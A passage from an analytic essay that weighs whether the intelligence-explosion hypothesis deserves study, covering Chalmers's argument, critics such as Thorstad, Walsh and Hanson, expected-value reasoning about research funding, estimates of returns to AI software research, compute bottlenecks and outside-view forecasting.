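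*What Should We Do in Science?* replies that we can judge whether research is worthwhile without predicting what it will discover. Governments pay for fusion experiments without knowing whether fusion power will be commercially useful, because the experiments have a good chance of answering that question. Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the Scheme of Futures*, suggests constructing several scenarios of how science might develop, so that we do not judge an idea's promise by a single forecast. Shaw himself thinks that people can sometimes predict research with some success. If nobody could judge an idea's prospects at all, we would have no reason to prefer one idea to another, and Peirce's physicist would have to take the genie seriously. Shaw's doubt is a good reason not to reject an idea for failing a single standard, but researchers still have to compare ideas.

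Duerr and Fischer combine several standards in what they call a "virtue-economic account". A competent and impartial judge weighs the benefits of developing an idea against the mental effort it takes. The benefits are the virtues that researchers can reasonably expect the developed idea to have, such as fitting the evidence, explaining a lot and connecting separate fields. The effort is lower when an idea is simple, resembles something familiar or suggests its own next steps. The judge's weights should also make sense of past successes such as special relativity, but reasonable judges can still disagree.

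By this account, the intelligence explosion has fairly good prospects as a topic. It connects computer science, economics and the philosophy of mind, and researchers can start with little effort by borrowing existing models of growth. The idea is harder to test. Fischer has extended the account to experiments, whose virtues include precision and a clear signal. Continued improvement in AI is a poor signal because Good and Walsh would both expect it, although Walsh doubts there will be an intelligence explosion. A better experiment would measure whether each round of improvement is larger than the last. Economists would want to know the answer even if it was no. Duerr and Fischer give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, from which physicists expected to learn a great deal whether they found the Higgs boson or ruled it out.

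Duerr and Fischer deliberately leave out practical benefits and material costs. This makes sense for judging pure science, but most people who want to study the Singularity care about it because it might cure every disease or kill everyone.

### The argument from stakes

Chalmers gives a practical reason to study the possibility of an intelligence explosion. It could end poverty or end the human race, so "if there is even a small chance" of one, he thinks we should consider what forms it might take and whether we can influence the outcome. He didn't think the chance was especially small. In 2010 he put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than one half, though he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

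A small chance of an enormous event does not by itself make study worthwhile, because the study also has to do some good. It pays if

p × q × V > C,

where

- p is the probability that the claim is true,
- q is the chance that study helps if the claim is true,
- V is the value of that help,
- C is the full cost of the study, including the other work that people give up to do it.

Say that a research programme costs $10 million and that its help would be worth $100 billion. If q is 1%, then q × V is $1 billion, and the programme pays if the probability of the Singularity exceeds 1%. The answer depends heavily on q:

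| Chance that study helps if the claim is true | Study pays if the claim's probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | never |

In the last row, the programme would break even only if the Singularity were certain. So a person could be sure that machines will transform the world and still think research on the subject is a waste of money. Perhaps nobody can affect the outcome, or it is too early to learn anything useful.

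Nobody knows q in advance, but a small study might help to estimate it. Suppose that p is 5%, and that there is a 10% chance that q is 1% and a 90% chance that it is only 0.01%. The average value of q is then about 0.11%, and the $10 million programme would bring in only about $5.5 million. Now suppose that someone could find out which value of q is right for $100,000. One time in ten they would learn that the programme is worth $50 million, and they would go ahead and gain $40 million. The rest of the time they would stop. On average they would gain

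0.1 × 40 − 0.1 = 3.9 million dollars.

The preliminary study is worth doing even though launching the whole programme immediately would be a mistake. This is the best argument for Chalmers's proposal, since he was asking philosophers to think about the Singularity, including whether anyone could influence it, and that requires few resources.

The formula also leaves out the value of learning that a claim is false, which Nyrup's model includes. Suppose the Singularity has only a 0.5% chance of happening. With q at 1%, that chance gives the programme an expected benefit of $5 million, half its cost. But suppose worried governments will otherwise waste $100 million on preparations, and the programme has a 20% chance of showing them that they need not worry. That adds nearly $20 million, which brings the expected benefit above the cost. A sceptic may therefore have a good reason to fund research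 on an idea that other people take too seriously.

### An objection from someone who agrees

The economist Robin Hanson criticised Chalmers's paper although he accepted its main prediction. Hanson expects vast increases in mental capacity within centuries, based only on historical trends. By his figures, the human population doubled about every hundred thousand years when people foraged and about every thousand years once they farmed. The world economy has doubled about every fifteen years over the last century, and another jump of the same size could make it double every few months.

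Hanson complains that Chalmers makes such weak claims about the future that an expert learns little from them. Ordinary progress would eventually produce something that counts as superintelligence on Chalmers's definition. The conflicts Chalmers fears, in which machines compete with us for resources or do not share our values, already occur between generations. Hanson therefore accepts a high p and does not deny that V is large, but he thinks q is low for a study this general.

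He does not think all study of the future is useless, since he himself proposes that courts strictly enforce retirement savings and bequests, so that younger and more capable minds will be in the habit of keeping promises to older ones. He also suggests that the conflict might differ from earlier ones, for example because people might copy minds directly instead of raising new ones from infancy.

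Researchers could follow Hanson's advice by studying more specific scenarios, but every added detail makes a scenario less likely. Suppose a vague scenario has a 50% chance of happening and studying it has a 0.01% chance of helping, while a specific one has a 5% chance of happening and studying it has a 1% chance of helping. Then p × q is 1 in 20,000 for the vague scenario and 1 in 2,000 for the specific one. If the stakes and costs are equal, studying the specific scenario has ten times the expected benefit, even though that scenario is only a tenth as likely.

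Hanson's comparison with generations is less convincing. Children share most of their parents' needs and feelings, and take about twenty years to grow up, which gives their parents time to influence them. Machines might differ in both respects. A contract protects the weaker side only while someone is able and willing to enforce it. Hanson admits that his proposal might not work in every scenario.

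### Pascal's mugging

A large enough V can make any study look worthwhile. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness was reason enough to live as a believer. Bostrom made it into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger sum. Pascal thinks this extremely unlikely, so the mugger keeps raising his offer until it makes up for the low probability. Pascal always decides by multiplying the payoff by its probability, so he hands over his wallet.

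Someone can do the same with the Singularity by counting everyone who might ever live in the galaxy. Say that this raises V from $100 billion to 10²⁰ dollars. With C at $10 million and q at 1%, study now pays if p exceeds

10⁷ / (0.01 × 10²⁰) = 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 100 billion.

Nobody can tell a probability like that from zero, and it would be just as hard to know whether the study would do more good than harm. The study might, for example, draw attention to the idea and encourage someone to build a dangerous machine sooner. With V this large, a tiny chance of making things worse would matter as much as a tiny chance of making them better.

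To avoid this problem, philosophers have suggested ignoring very small probabilities, putting a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be, or trusting a promise less as it gets bigger. Each has awkward results. Someone who puts a limit on value, for instance, may see little reason to save another million lives once enough lives are already at stake.

Chalmers's argument isn't a mugging if his estimates are anywhere near right. If an intelligence explosion is 5% likely and study has a 1% chance of helping, the chance of doing some good is 1 in 2,000, and people insure their houses against dangers about that unlikely. But the phrase "even a small chance" sets no lower limit, so anyone with a frightening enough story could use it. It is therefore sensible to check whether a study would still be worth its cost with a modest V. The $100 billion in the earlier example is modest, since the world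 economy produces that much in less than a day.

### If and then

Dennett's and Cegłowski's worry about distraction concerns C. Suppose the $10 million would have done $50 million worth of good if spent on preventing fraud by existing software. The true cost of studying the Singularity is then $50 million, and with q at 1% the study is worth funding only if p exceeds 5%. If a rich donor would otherwise have spent the money on a yacht, the true cost is much lower.

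The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a more general version of this charge in *If and Then* (2007), which is about nanotechnology and plans to enhance people's bodies and minds. He objected to arguments that start with an "if" about a technology that might be possible and move to a "then" about a consequence that needs attention now. An example would be "if machines could one day outthink us, then we must decide who will control them". By the end of the sentence, the reader has stopped thinking about the "if". Nordmann thought ethical concern was scarce, and that people were wasting it on incredible futures while real developments needed it.

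Rebecca Roache, also a philosopher, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that the worry about speculation is a distraction. She argued that ethicists should direct their concern to wherever it will do the most good, rather than favour a problem just because it is current or likely. She added that if they refused to discuss speculative cases, scientists would have to proceed without ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics would have to stop.

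Nordmann identified a real mistake, which is counting V without multiplying it by p. Roache has the better remedy, because putting p back in corrects the mistake without refusing to think about anything improbable. But her rule depends on estimates that nobody can check for decades, and people will be tempted to choose estimates that favour the work they already wanted to do. People working on a present problem can usually find out fairly soon whether their work helped, and can change course if it did not. That is a good reason to expect q to be higher for present problems, though not always high enough to make up for a much smaller V.

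The dispute also depends on whether concern about the Singularity takes attention away from present problems. It does when a regulator delays a rule about medical software to attend a conference on superintelligence, but not when a philosopher studies the Singularity instead of some other puzzle about personal identity.

### A few people on an unpopular idea

An idea can be worth somebody's time without being worth yours. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, examines how a field should divide its researchers among rival approaches. When every scientist works on the theory most likely to be true, the field has nothing to fall back on if that theory fails.

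An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a field has 100 researchers and two rival theories, one with a 90% chance of being right and the other with a 10% chance. If a theory is right, each person working on it has an independent 5% chance of proving it. If all 100 work on the favourite, the chance that the field finds the answer is

0.9 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) ≈ 89.5%.

If ten of them move to the other theory, it is

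0.9 × (1 − 0.95⁹⁰) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 93.1%.

The last ten people on the favourite were adding almost nothing, because someone else would probably have found the proof anyway. The best division in this example is about 71 to 29. The field should still put about five people on the less popular theory if it had only a 1% chance of being right, but nobody if the chance were below about 0.6%, so the argument doesn't justify working on every strange idea. Nobody can prove a forecast in advance, so Kitcher's reasoning needs some adjustment, but researchers can divide up the claims behind a forecast in the same way.

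Kitcher pointed out that ambition can improve the division of labour. A scientist who wants the credit for a discovery may choose a neglected theory because fewer people are competing for it. But this does not work in the example, where each of the ten people on the unpopular theory has about a 0.4% chance of making the discovery and each of the other ninety has about 1%. A purely ambitious scientist would stay with the popular theory, and would have even more reason to if colleagues laughed at the ten. The field would have to make the unpopular theory more attractive, for instance by setting aside grants for it.

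Disagreement can also divide researchers well among competing theories without anyone planning it. Lichtenstein notes that the philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought that when scientists weigh the same virtues differently, some will pursue each theory, which spreads the field's risk. This works only if the people who favour an unpopular idea are able to pursue it.

Someone still has to choose the few unpopular ideas that get studied. Hasok Chang, a philosopher who wants science to pursue many lines of research at once, was asked how he would keep out the bad ones. He answered that he was saying how many there should be, and that which ones to include was a separate question. Duerr and Fischer suggest that a field could admit every idea that meets a minimum standard, or rank the ideas and start from the top. For practical subjects, it could also use rough estimates of p, q, V and C.

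If a field does assign five people to study the intelligence explosion, it should include some who doubt that one will happen. Much of the work's value may come from showing that the idea is wrong, and doubters will probably look harder for mistakes in it.

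## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good stated the case for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. Chalmers rewrote it as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion could see what they had to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is his term for superintelligence, the level he described by comparing people with mice. The argument runs:

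1. Barring defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
4. So, if no defeater intervenes, AI++ will exist before too long.

Here "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a worldwide ban. The definition has to be this narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the argument would amount only to the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

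### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster.

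Philosophers have objected to claims like these for decades. Roger Penrose argued that no computer can do what a human mind does, and John Searle argued that a perfect simulation of a brain might understand nothing. Chalmers avoids most of these objections by claiming less. His argument allows for machines other than ordinary computers, so if brains rely on exotic quantum processes, engineers could use those processes too. He also measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A machine that cured cancer without understanding anything would still change the world. The remaining objection is that something nonphysical steers the brain and that nobody could copy its effects. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

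The argument from evolution turned out to be weaker. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved no matter how rarely that happens, because planets without intelligence have nobody to ask the question. Our existence is therefore little evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce. In his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers said that such worries raised enough doubt to give this argument a secondary role, and he relied mainly on the argument from brain simulation.

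That creates a difficulty for the second premise, which requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving them does not make them more intelligent. Simulating a brain isn't either, because a perfect copy of a person is only as intelligent as that person. So the method that best supports the first premise does little to support the second. Chalmers replies that simulated people on fast computers could search for a better method, and that machine learning would be extendible from the start. Engineers have made most of their progress since 2010 with machine learning, and have come nowhere near simulating a human brain. This supports the second premise, but it also means that the best evidence for the first now comes from what the machines can do, and much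 less from philosophy.

Walsh quotes the remark about machine learning and objects that it confuses the ability to do a task well with the ability to get better at it. When he wrote in 2016, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but speech recognition had not helped to improve deep learning, which people had to do slowly themselves. He adds that we find it much easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning in general.

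This objection was strong for the systems of 2016, but it is weaker for systems that write software, because that is part of designing a learning algorithm. Chalmers had allowed for this. His argument requires only an ability that helps its owner create things with more of the same ability, not general intelligence, and he gave programming as an example. Walsh also observed that learning algorithms often reach a ceiling on a task, after which no amount of adjustment helps, and this still holds.

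Walsh also asks why the process should take off at human intelligence. Our intelligence is one region on a scale that runs up from the cockroach, and the tipping point, if there is one, could be well above us. Believers sometimes answer that we are the only animals that can design new intelligence. Walsh points out that this assumes what they need to prove, that we can design a machine intelligent enough to start the explosion.

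### The step that carries the weight

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. Then 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase, since

1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107.

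If the thesis fails and each gain is half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), as in Walsh's example, the machines never get more than about 21% beyond where they started.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He answered briefly that even among people, small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what gets designed. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

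Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, raises three objections to the Turing example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that returns stay high for generation after generation. Second, many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things. Third, the difference in design ability was not obviously small, and it was enormous if we judge Turing by what he designed. Thorstad is right on all three points, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little support.

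Chalmers had hoped that someone would examine the proportionality thesis earlier. He suspected that the whole argument might depend on it, and he said it was a mild disappointment that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, came close to examining it when he objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument defines every step as an increase of at least a fixed size, so the steps cannot keep shrinking. This answers the objection as McDermott put it, but we still need a reason to believe that each machine can take a step of that size, and the proportionality thesis is the only reason offered.

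The best challenge he reported came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, who applied Good's reasoning to schools. A superteacher would be one who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". This parody has the same form as Good's argument, but hardly anyone believes its conclusion, which shows that the form proves nothing without something like the proportionality thesis. A teacher who is 10% better than her colleagues does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better than theirs, and she has to work with human brains. Believers can reply that machine designers do not have to work with human brains, but they then need evidence about machine design.

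### What else could stop it

An explosion could also happen and not matter much if the ability that grows has little connection with the abilities we care about. Machines could become extremely good programmers and remain mediocre at medicine or diplomacy. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He expects enough abilities to rise together to make an explosion interesting, but admits that nobody knows how closely they are linked.

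Some defeaters are situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, because people or machines may not want to build anything more intelligent, or may stop others from doing so. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees that disinclination is the most likely defeater but does not think it very likely, since technology and market forces are hard to resist politically. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the American government might block such research, they agreed that it would not, because a ban would make another country more likely to succeed first.

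Chalmers counts a shortage of resources as a defeater, which makes his argument harder to refute than it looks. If machines could design better machines but ran out of electricity, his conclusion would still hold, even though no superintelligence had appeared. He acknowledges that the line between lacking an ability and being unable to use it is blurry, and he expects there to be enough energy for many generations of machines. But a reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to estimate how probable each defeater is.

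Chalmers counted seven commentators who rejected the Singularity outright, and only three of those engaged with his arguments in detail. Several others worried that machines would lack a body or a culture, and he replied that engineers could supply both. Selmer Bringsjord argued that a machine of one computational class can never build a machine of a higher class. Chalmers answered that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, which would leave plenty of room for improvement within it.

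Hanson said that ordinary progress would produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, and that 300 years at that rate would add 90 points, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person. Dennett's one concrete objection was that any measure of intelligence we devise will be biased towards human concerns. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something people care about, and noted that Dennett had given no reason to deny any of the premises.

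### Thorstad's five doubts

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may reach roughly human intelligence. He doubts that a long period of accelerating growth would then leave them hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than we are. The claim he doubts is stronger than Chalmers's, which allows decades for each step, so an objection to one does not always weaken the other.

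Thorstad first argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In Bostrom's model it does so in under eighteen months and then approaches infinity. Rapid growth usually slows, and Thorstad gives the example of a well-known 1960 model of the world's population. The model fitted past data closely and had the population becoming infinite in 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

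He also argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use them up, like fish in a pond that nobody restocks. In the 1950s a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. Replacing people with machines would not remove the problem, because even better researchers would draw on the same shrinking supply of ideas.

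Bottlenecks could also limit an intelligence explosion. If engineers made nine-tenths of a process infinitely fast but could not speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process would go only ten times faster. Some steps, such as mining materials and building factories, will probably be hard to speed up. Computer hardware also faces physical and financial limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them into the same space produces more heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

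Finally, Thorstad thinks that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil.

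This last doubt is less solid than it looks, because it depends on the scale. In chess, a 400-point rating lead means odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Walsh, who is skeptical of the Singularity, notes that exponential growth is linear on a logarithmic scale. Thorstad invites believers to propose a measure on which intelligence has grown exponentially. Such a measure would be easy to construct, but it would be much harder to show that it measures what matters for designing the next machine.

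Walsh himself raises two possible limits. Intelligence may have an undiscovered ceiling, just as there seems to be a limit to how many stable friendships a person can keep up, and we have no reason to assume that the ceiling is far above us. Some problems also grow too quickly for faster computers to help much. If the number of steps doubles with every item added, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items. He concedes that this applies to the worst cases, and that AI mostly uses shortcuts that work well enough. People face the same hard problems, so a machine could fail at them and still be far more intelligent than we are.

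Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is more damaging. In Bostrom's account, the speed of progress equals the design effort going into a machine divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises with the machine's intelligence while the difficulty stays constant, growth is only exponential. To get an explosion within months, Bostrom supposes that the difficulty falls as intelligence rises. He bases this on the history of computing, in which he says capacity doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. But researchers had to work about eighteen times as hard to double the capacity of chips in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad also complains that Bostrom mistakes ordinary improvements for signs of an explosion. A machine might absorb the whole Library of Congress, for instance, but humanity already has that library, and it has helped us only to a limited extent. This example is less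 persuasive, since no person has read more than a tiny part of the library.

Thorstad became a little more cautious over time. In an earlier version under the same title, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low credence" in the hypothesis. In the published version, he calls the assumptions "undersupported" and recommends low credence. He still thinks it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, but he now adds that others may disagree.

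### Turning diminishing returns into a number

Most people on both sides accept that discoveries get harder. They disagree about whether machine researchers would improve fast enough to make up for it. Economists quantify this with r, the number of times software doubles in capability each time the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the amount it does is proportional to the software's capability, and that nothing else holds it back.

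To double the software once, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the machines doing the research are now twice as productive, so the doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last one. If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Say that the first doubling takes a year:

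| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 years |
| 1 | equally long | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 53 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 1,023 years |

The table shows why "diminishing returns" is too vague to be an objection. At r = 0.7, returns diminish enough to rule out an explosion in months, but the software still becomes a thousand times better within a long lifetime. That might be fast enough for Chalmers, who required only that superintelligence arrive within decades, if software a thousand times better counts as superintelligence. At r = 0.5, his premise is seriously in doubt.

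Thorstad, following Bloom and colleagues, uses the history of chips as an example of ideas getting harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while research effort per year grew eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. If total effort grew at the same rate, r was roughly 21 / 4.2, or 5. Ideas about chips did become much harder to find, but returns were still far above the level needed for acceleration. The loop was missing, because a chip with twice as many transistors did not do twice as much chip research. Falling research productivity therefore does not refute the intelligence explosion unless it falls too fast, and a critic has to argue either that it does or that the loop will not close.

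Estimates of r for AI software are shaky. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and others have tried to estimate r from the history of particular fields. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all leave a substantial probability that r is above 1. The post also argues that these estimates rest on weak data and inaccurate models of how research works.

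*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a forecast by the research group Forethought, builds on such estimates. It starts from the moment when AI can fully automate AI research, and gives a 60% probability that progress then accelerates and a 40% probability that it slows down. It assumes that automation would at first speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 32, and that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching its limits. The forecast uses many simulation runs, each with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of progress happened within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did.

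These percentages are less precise than they look, because they depend on the ranges the authors chose. Someone who thought r was probably 0.7 would get very different results from the same model. Other forecasts do not provide much of a check. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued earlier in 2025 that returns might well be high enough for acceleration, but *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* acknowledges that both papers draw heavily on the same estimates, which Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. An error in those estimates would probably make both papers wrong.

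### Can thinking replace computers?

The calculation with r assumed that nothing else limits research, but computing power is the obvious possible limit. Testing a new training method requires training a system with it. A million brilliant machine researchers sharing a fixed number of chips may spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a standard formula where thinking and computing matter equally at the start, giving the laboratory a hundred times as much thinking but no more computers raises research output about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2. If it is 0.5, output almost doubles, and even unlimited thinking would never more than double it. An intelligence explosion through software alone is therefore plausible if the elasticity is 2, but not if it is 0.5.

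*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is a first attempt to estimate this elasticity, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline model, computing and labour were strong substitutes, which supports the case for an intelligence explosion. But the answer depends on how large the experiments need to be. Researchers can do without much extra computing power if small experiments are enough, but if progress requires experiments as large as the most advanced systems, computing power may remain a bottleneck even after machines take over the intellectual work.

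Four firms is a small sample, and the figures for computing and wages were hard to construct. The firms were also choosing between somewhat more staff and somewhat more computers. An intelligence explosion would involve thousands of times more thinking with the same computers, which no firm has experienced.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that a more intelligent researcher can choose better physical experiments but cannot make each one finish sooner, though this matters much less for purely digital work. Work on AI software is among the most digital kinds of research, so his argument bears more on what a superintelligence could do once it existed than on whether one could arise.

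### Looking for signs in the economy

The economist William Nordhaus looked instead for signs of an approaching Singularity in economic statistics. In the growth model of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the main question is again substitution, this time between information and everything else. If computers can substitute for most other things, people and firms will spend a growing share of their money on them as they get cheaper, and growth will accelerate. If they cannot, cheaper computing soon adds little to growth, because people still want houses and haircuts. Nordhaus devised several tests of which way the economy was heading and concluded that the Singularity was not near.

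Thorstad cites this work as a discussion of weaker economic claims that deserve serious consideration, and he rightly separates them from the hypothesis he attacks. AI research is a small part of the economy, so software could improve at an accelerating rate for some time before anyone noticed it in national statistics. Nordhaus also published before businesses had begun to use language models. His tests are good evidence that the economy had not begun to take off by then, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside an AI laboratory now.

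### The evidence in 2026

People can now measure some of this directly, because AI systems do part of the work of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, with the caveat that this finding relies on limited data and simplified models. It also argues that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent one if automation advances quickly enough. It finds the evidence on computing power mixed. The little data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody is sure whether they do.

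They also conclude that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Sceptics and believers can therefore disagree specifically about whether the gains will reach that threshold. Walsh could argue that the last stretch will be the hardest, as it often has been in AI, while a believer could argue that gains which have grown this quickly are unlikely to stop just short.

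The most striking figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic has an interest in how capable its product appears, and it used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the figure is accurate, it describes who leads the work and not how fast the work goes. Suppose that Claude finished its 26% instantly and that people did the rest at their old pace. The whole would then go only

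1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude presumably helps with the other 74% too, or smaller, since people have to check what it does.

More figures of this kind will not settle the matter, because both sides expect machines to do a growing share of the research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* recommends targeted experiments. For example, a laboratory could have one group look for better training methods using a tenth of the usual computing power, then test those methods on a full-sized system. If the methods worked about as well as those from a fully equipped group, a shortage of chips would be a poor reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. If they mostly failed at full size, believers would have to explain where the extra computing power would come from.

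## What the records of forecasters and sceptics show

Until someone runs such experiments, many people will judge the Singularity by how similar forecasts turned out, not by its own details. This is called taking the outside view, and it often works well. For example, to estimate how long a new kitchen will take, it helps to ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took, because a list of the jobs involved will leave out whatever goes wrong.

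An outside-view forecast depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases chosen for comparison. Other kitchens are the obvious class for a new kitchen, but the right class for the Singularity is much less clear. Believers can take the outside view too, and Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, note that Kurzweil does so when he treats evolution, technology and computing as examples of one accelerating trend.

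### Doom, gadgets and growth

Failed prophecies of doom are weaker evidence against the Singularity than critics suggest. Critics argue that people have predicted the end of the world many times and it has never come, so the Singularity has almost no chance. But if a prophecy of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it, so the record would contain no successes however dangerous the past had been. Most of the prophets also relied on revelation, whereas Good described a mechanism. Kurzweil differs from the prophets of doom in another way, because he looks forward to the Singularity, though prophecies of paradise have done no better.

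Overpromised technologies are a more favourable comparison than prophecies of doom, because far more of the forecasts came true. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the year 2000. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) describes how Richard Albright later had eight experts grade the list on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better, and about 45% passed. Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and business computers scored well, while human hibernation scored badly. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, because they had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the list.

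Hanson (2008) compared the Singularity to past jumps in economic growth. On the rough figures he used against Chalmers, farming made growth about 100 times faster, and industry made it about 67 times faster again. Another jump of that size would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between

15 / 100 = 0.15 years and 15 / 67 ≈ 0.22 years,

or about eight to twelve weeks.

These jumps are a poor guide to when the next one will come. Our species has had two in roughly 300,000 years, which makes another one this century very unlikely. But if we count doublings instead of years, the next jump could already be due, because farming societies doubled about ten times in the ten thousand years before industry, and at the present rate ten doublings take only 150 years. Two jumps are too few to show which calculation is better.

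Armstrong and Sotala tested Hanson's model by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. If Protestantism was a fluke, and the industrial revolution could not have happened without it, then the date of the industrial revolution was partly luck, and a model that treats the date as inevitable must be wrong. They do not claim that this is what happened, but anyone who accepts the model has to reject it, and they report that the model conflicts with many plausible views of history. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, did better because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe.

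Someone who cannot choose between the three classes could average them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a Singularity this century is 1% judging by prophecies of doom, 30% judging by technology forecasts and 50% judging by jumps in growth. A person who puts 80% of the weight on doom and 10% on each of the others gets about 9%. A person who puts the 80% on growth instead gets about 43%. Two people can therefore both take the outside view and still reach very different estimates.

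People can defend their choice of reference class more easily if they made it before knowing how its members turned out, and if they can say what causes those members share with the new forecast. It also helps to match the class to the claim. Technology forecasts are relevant to Kurzweil's date, and growth jumps are relevant to how fast things might change afterwards. But none of the three classes contains a machine that designed its own successor, which is the feature Good's argument depends on. The outside view can give a starting probability here, but it cannot replace examining the argument.

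### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The closest comparison for a forecast about AI is other forecasts about AI. Two researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, collected 257 of them going back to 1950, and 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each of these into a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the 50% year if the forecaster named one. For phrases such as "during this century", he judged the year from the passage.

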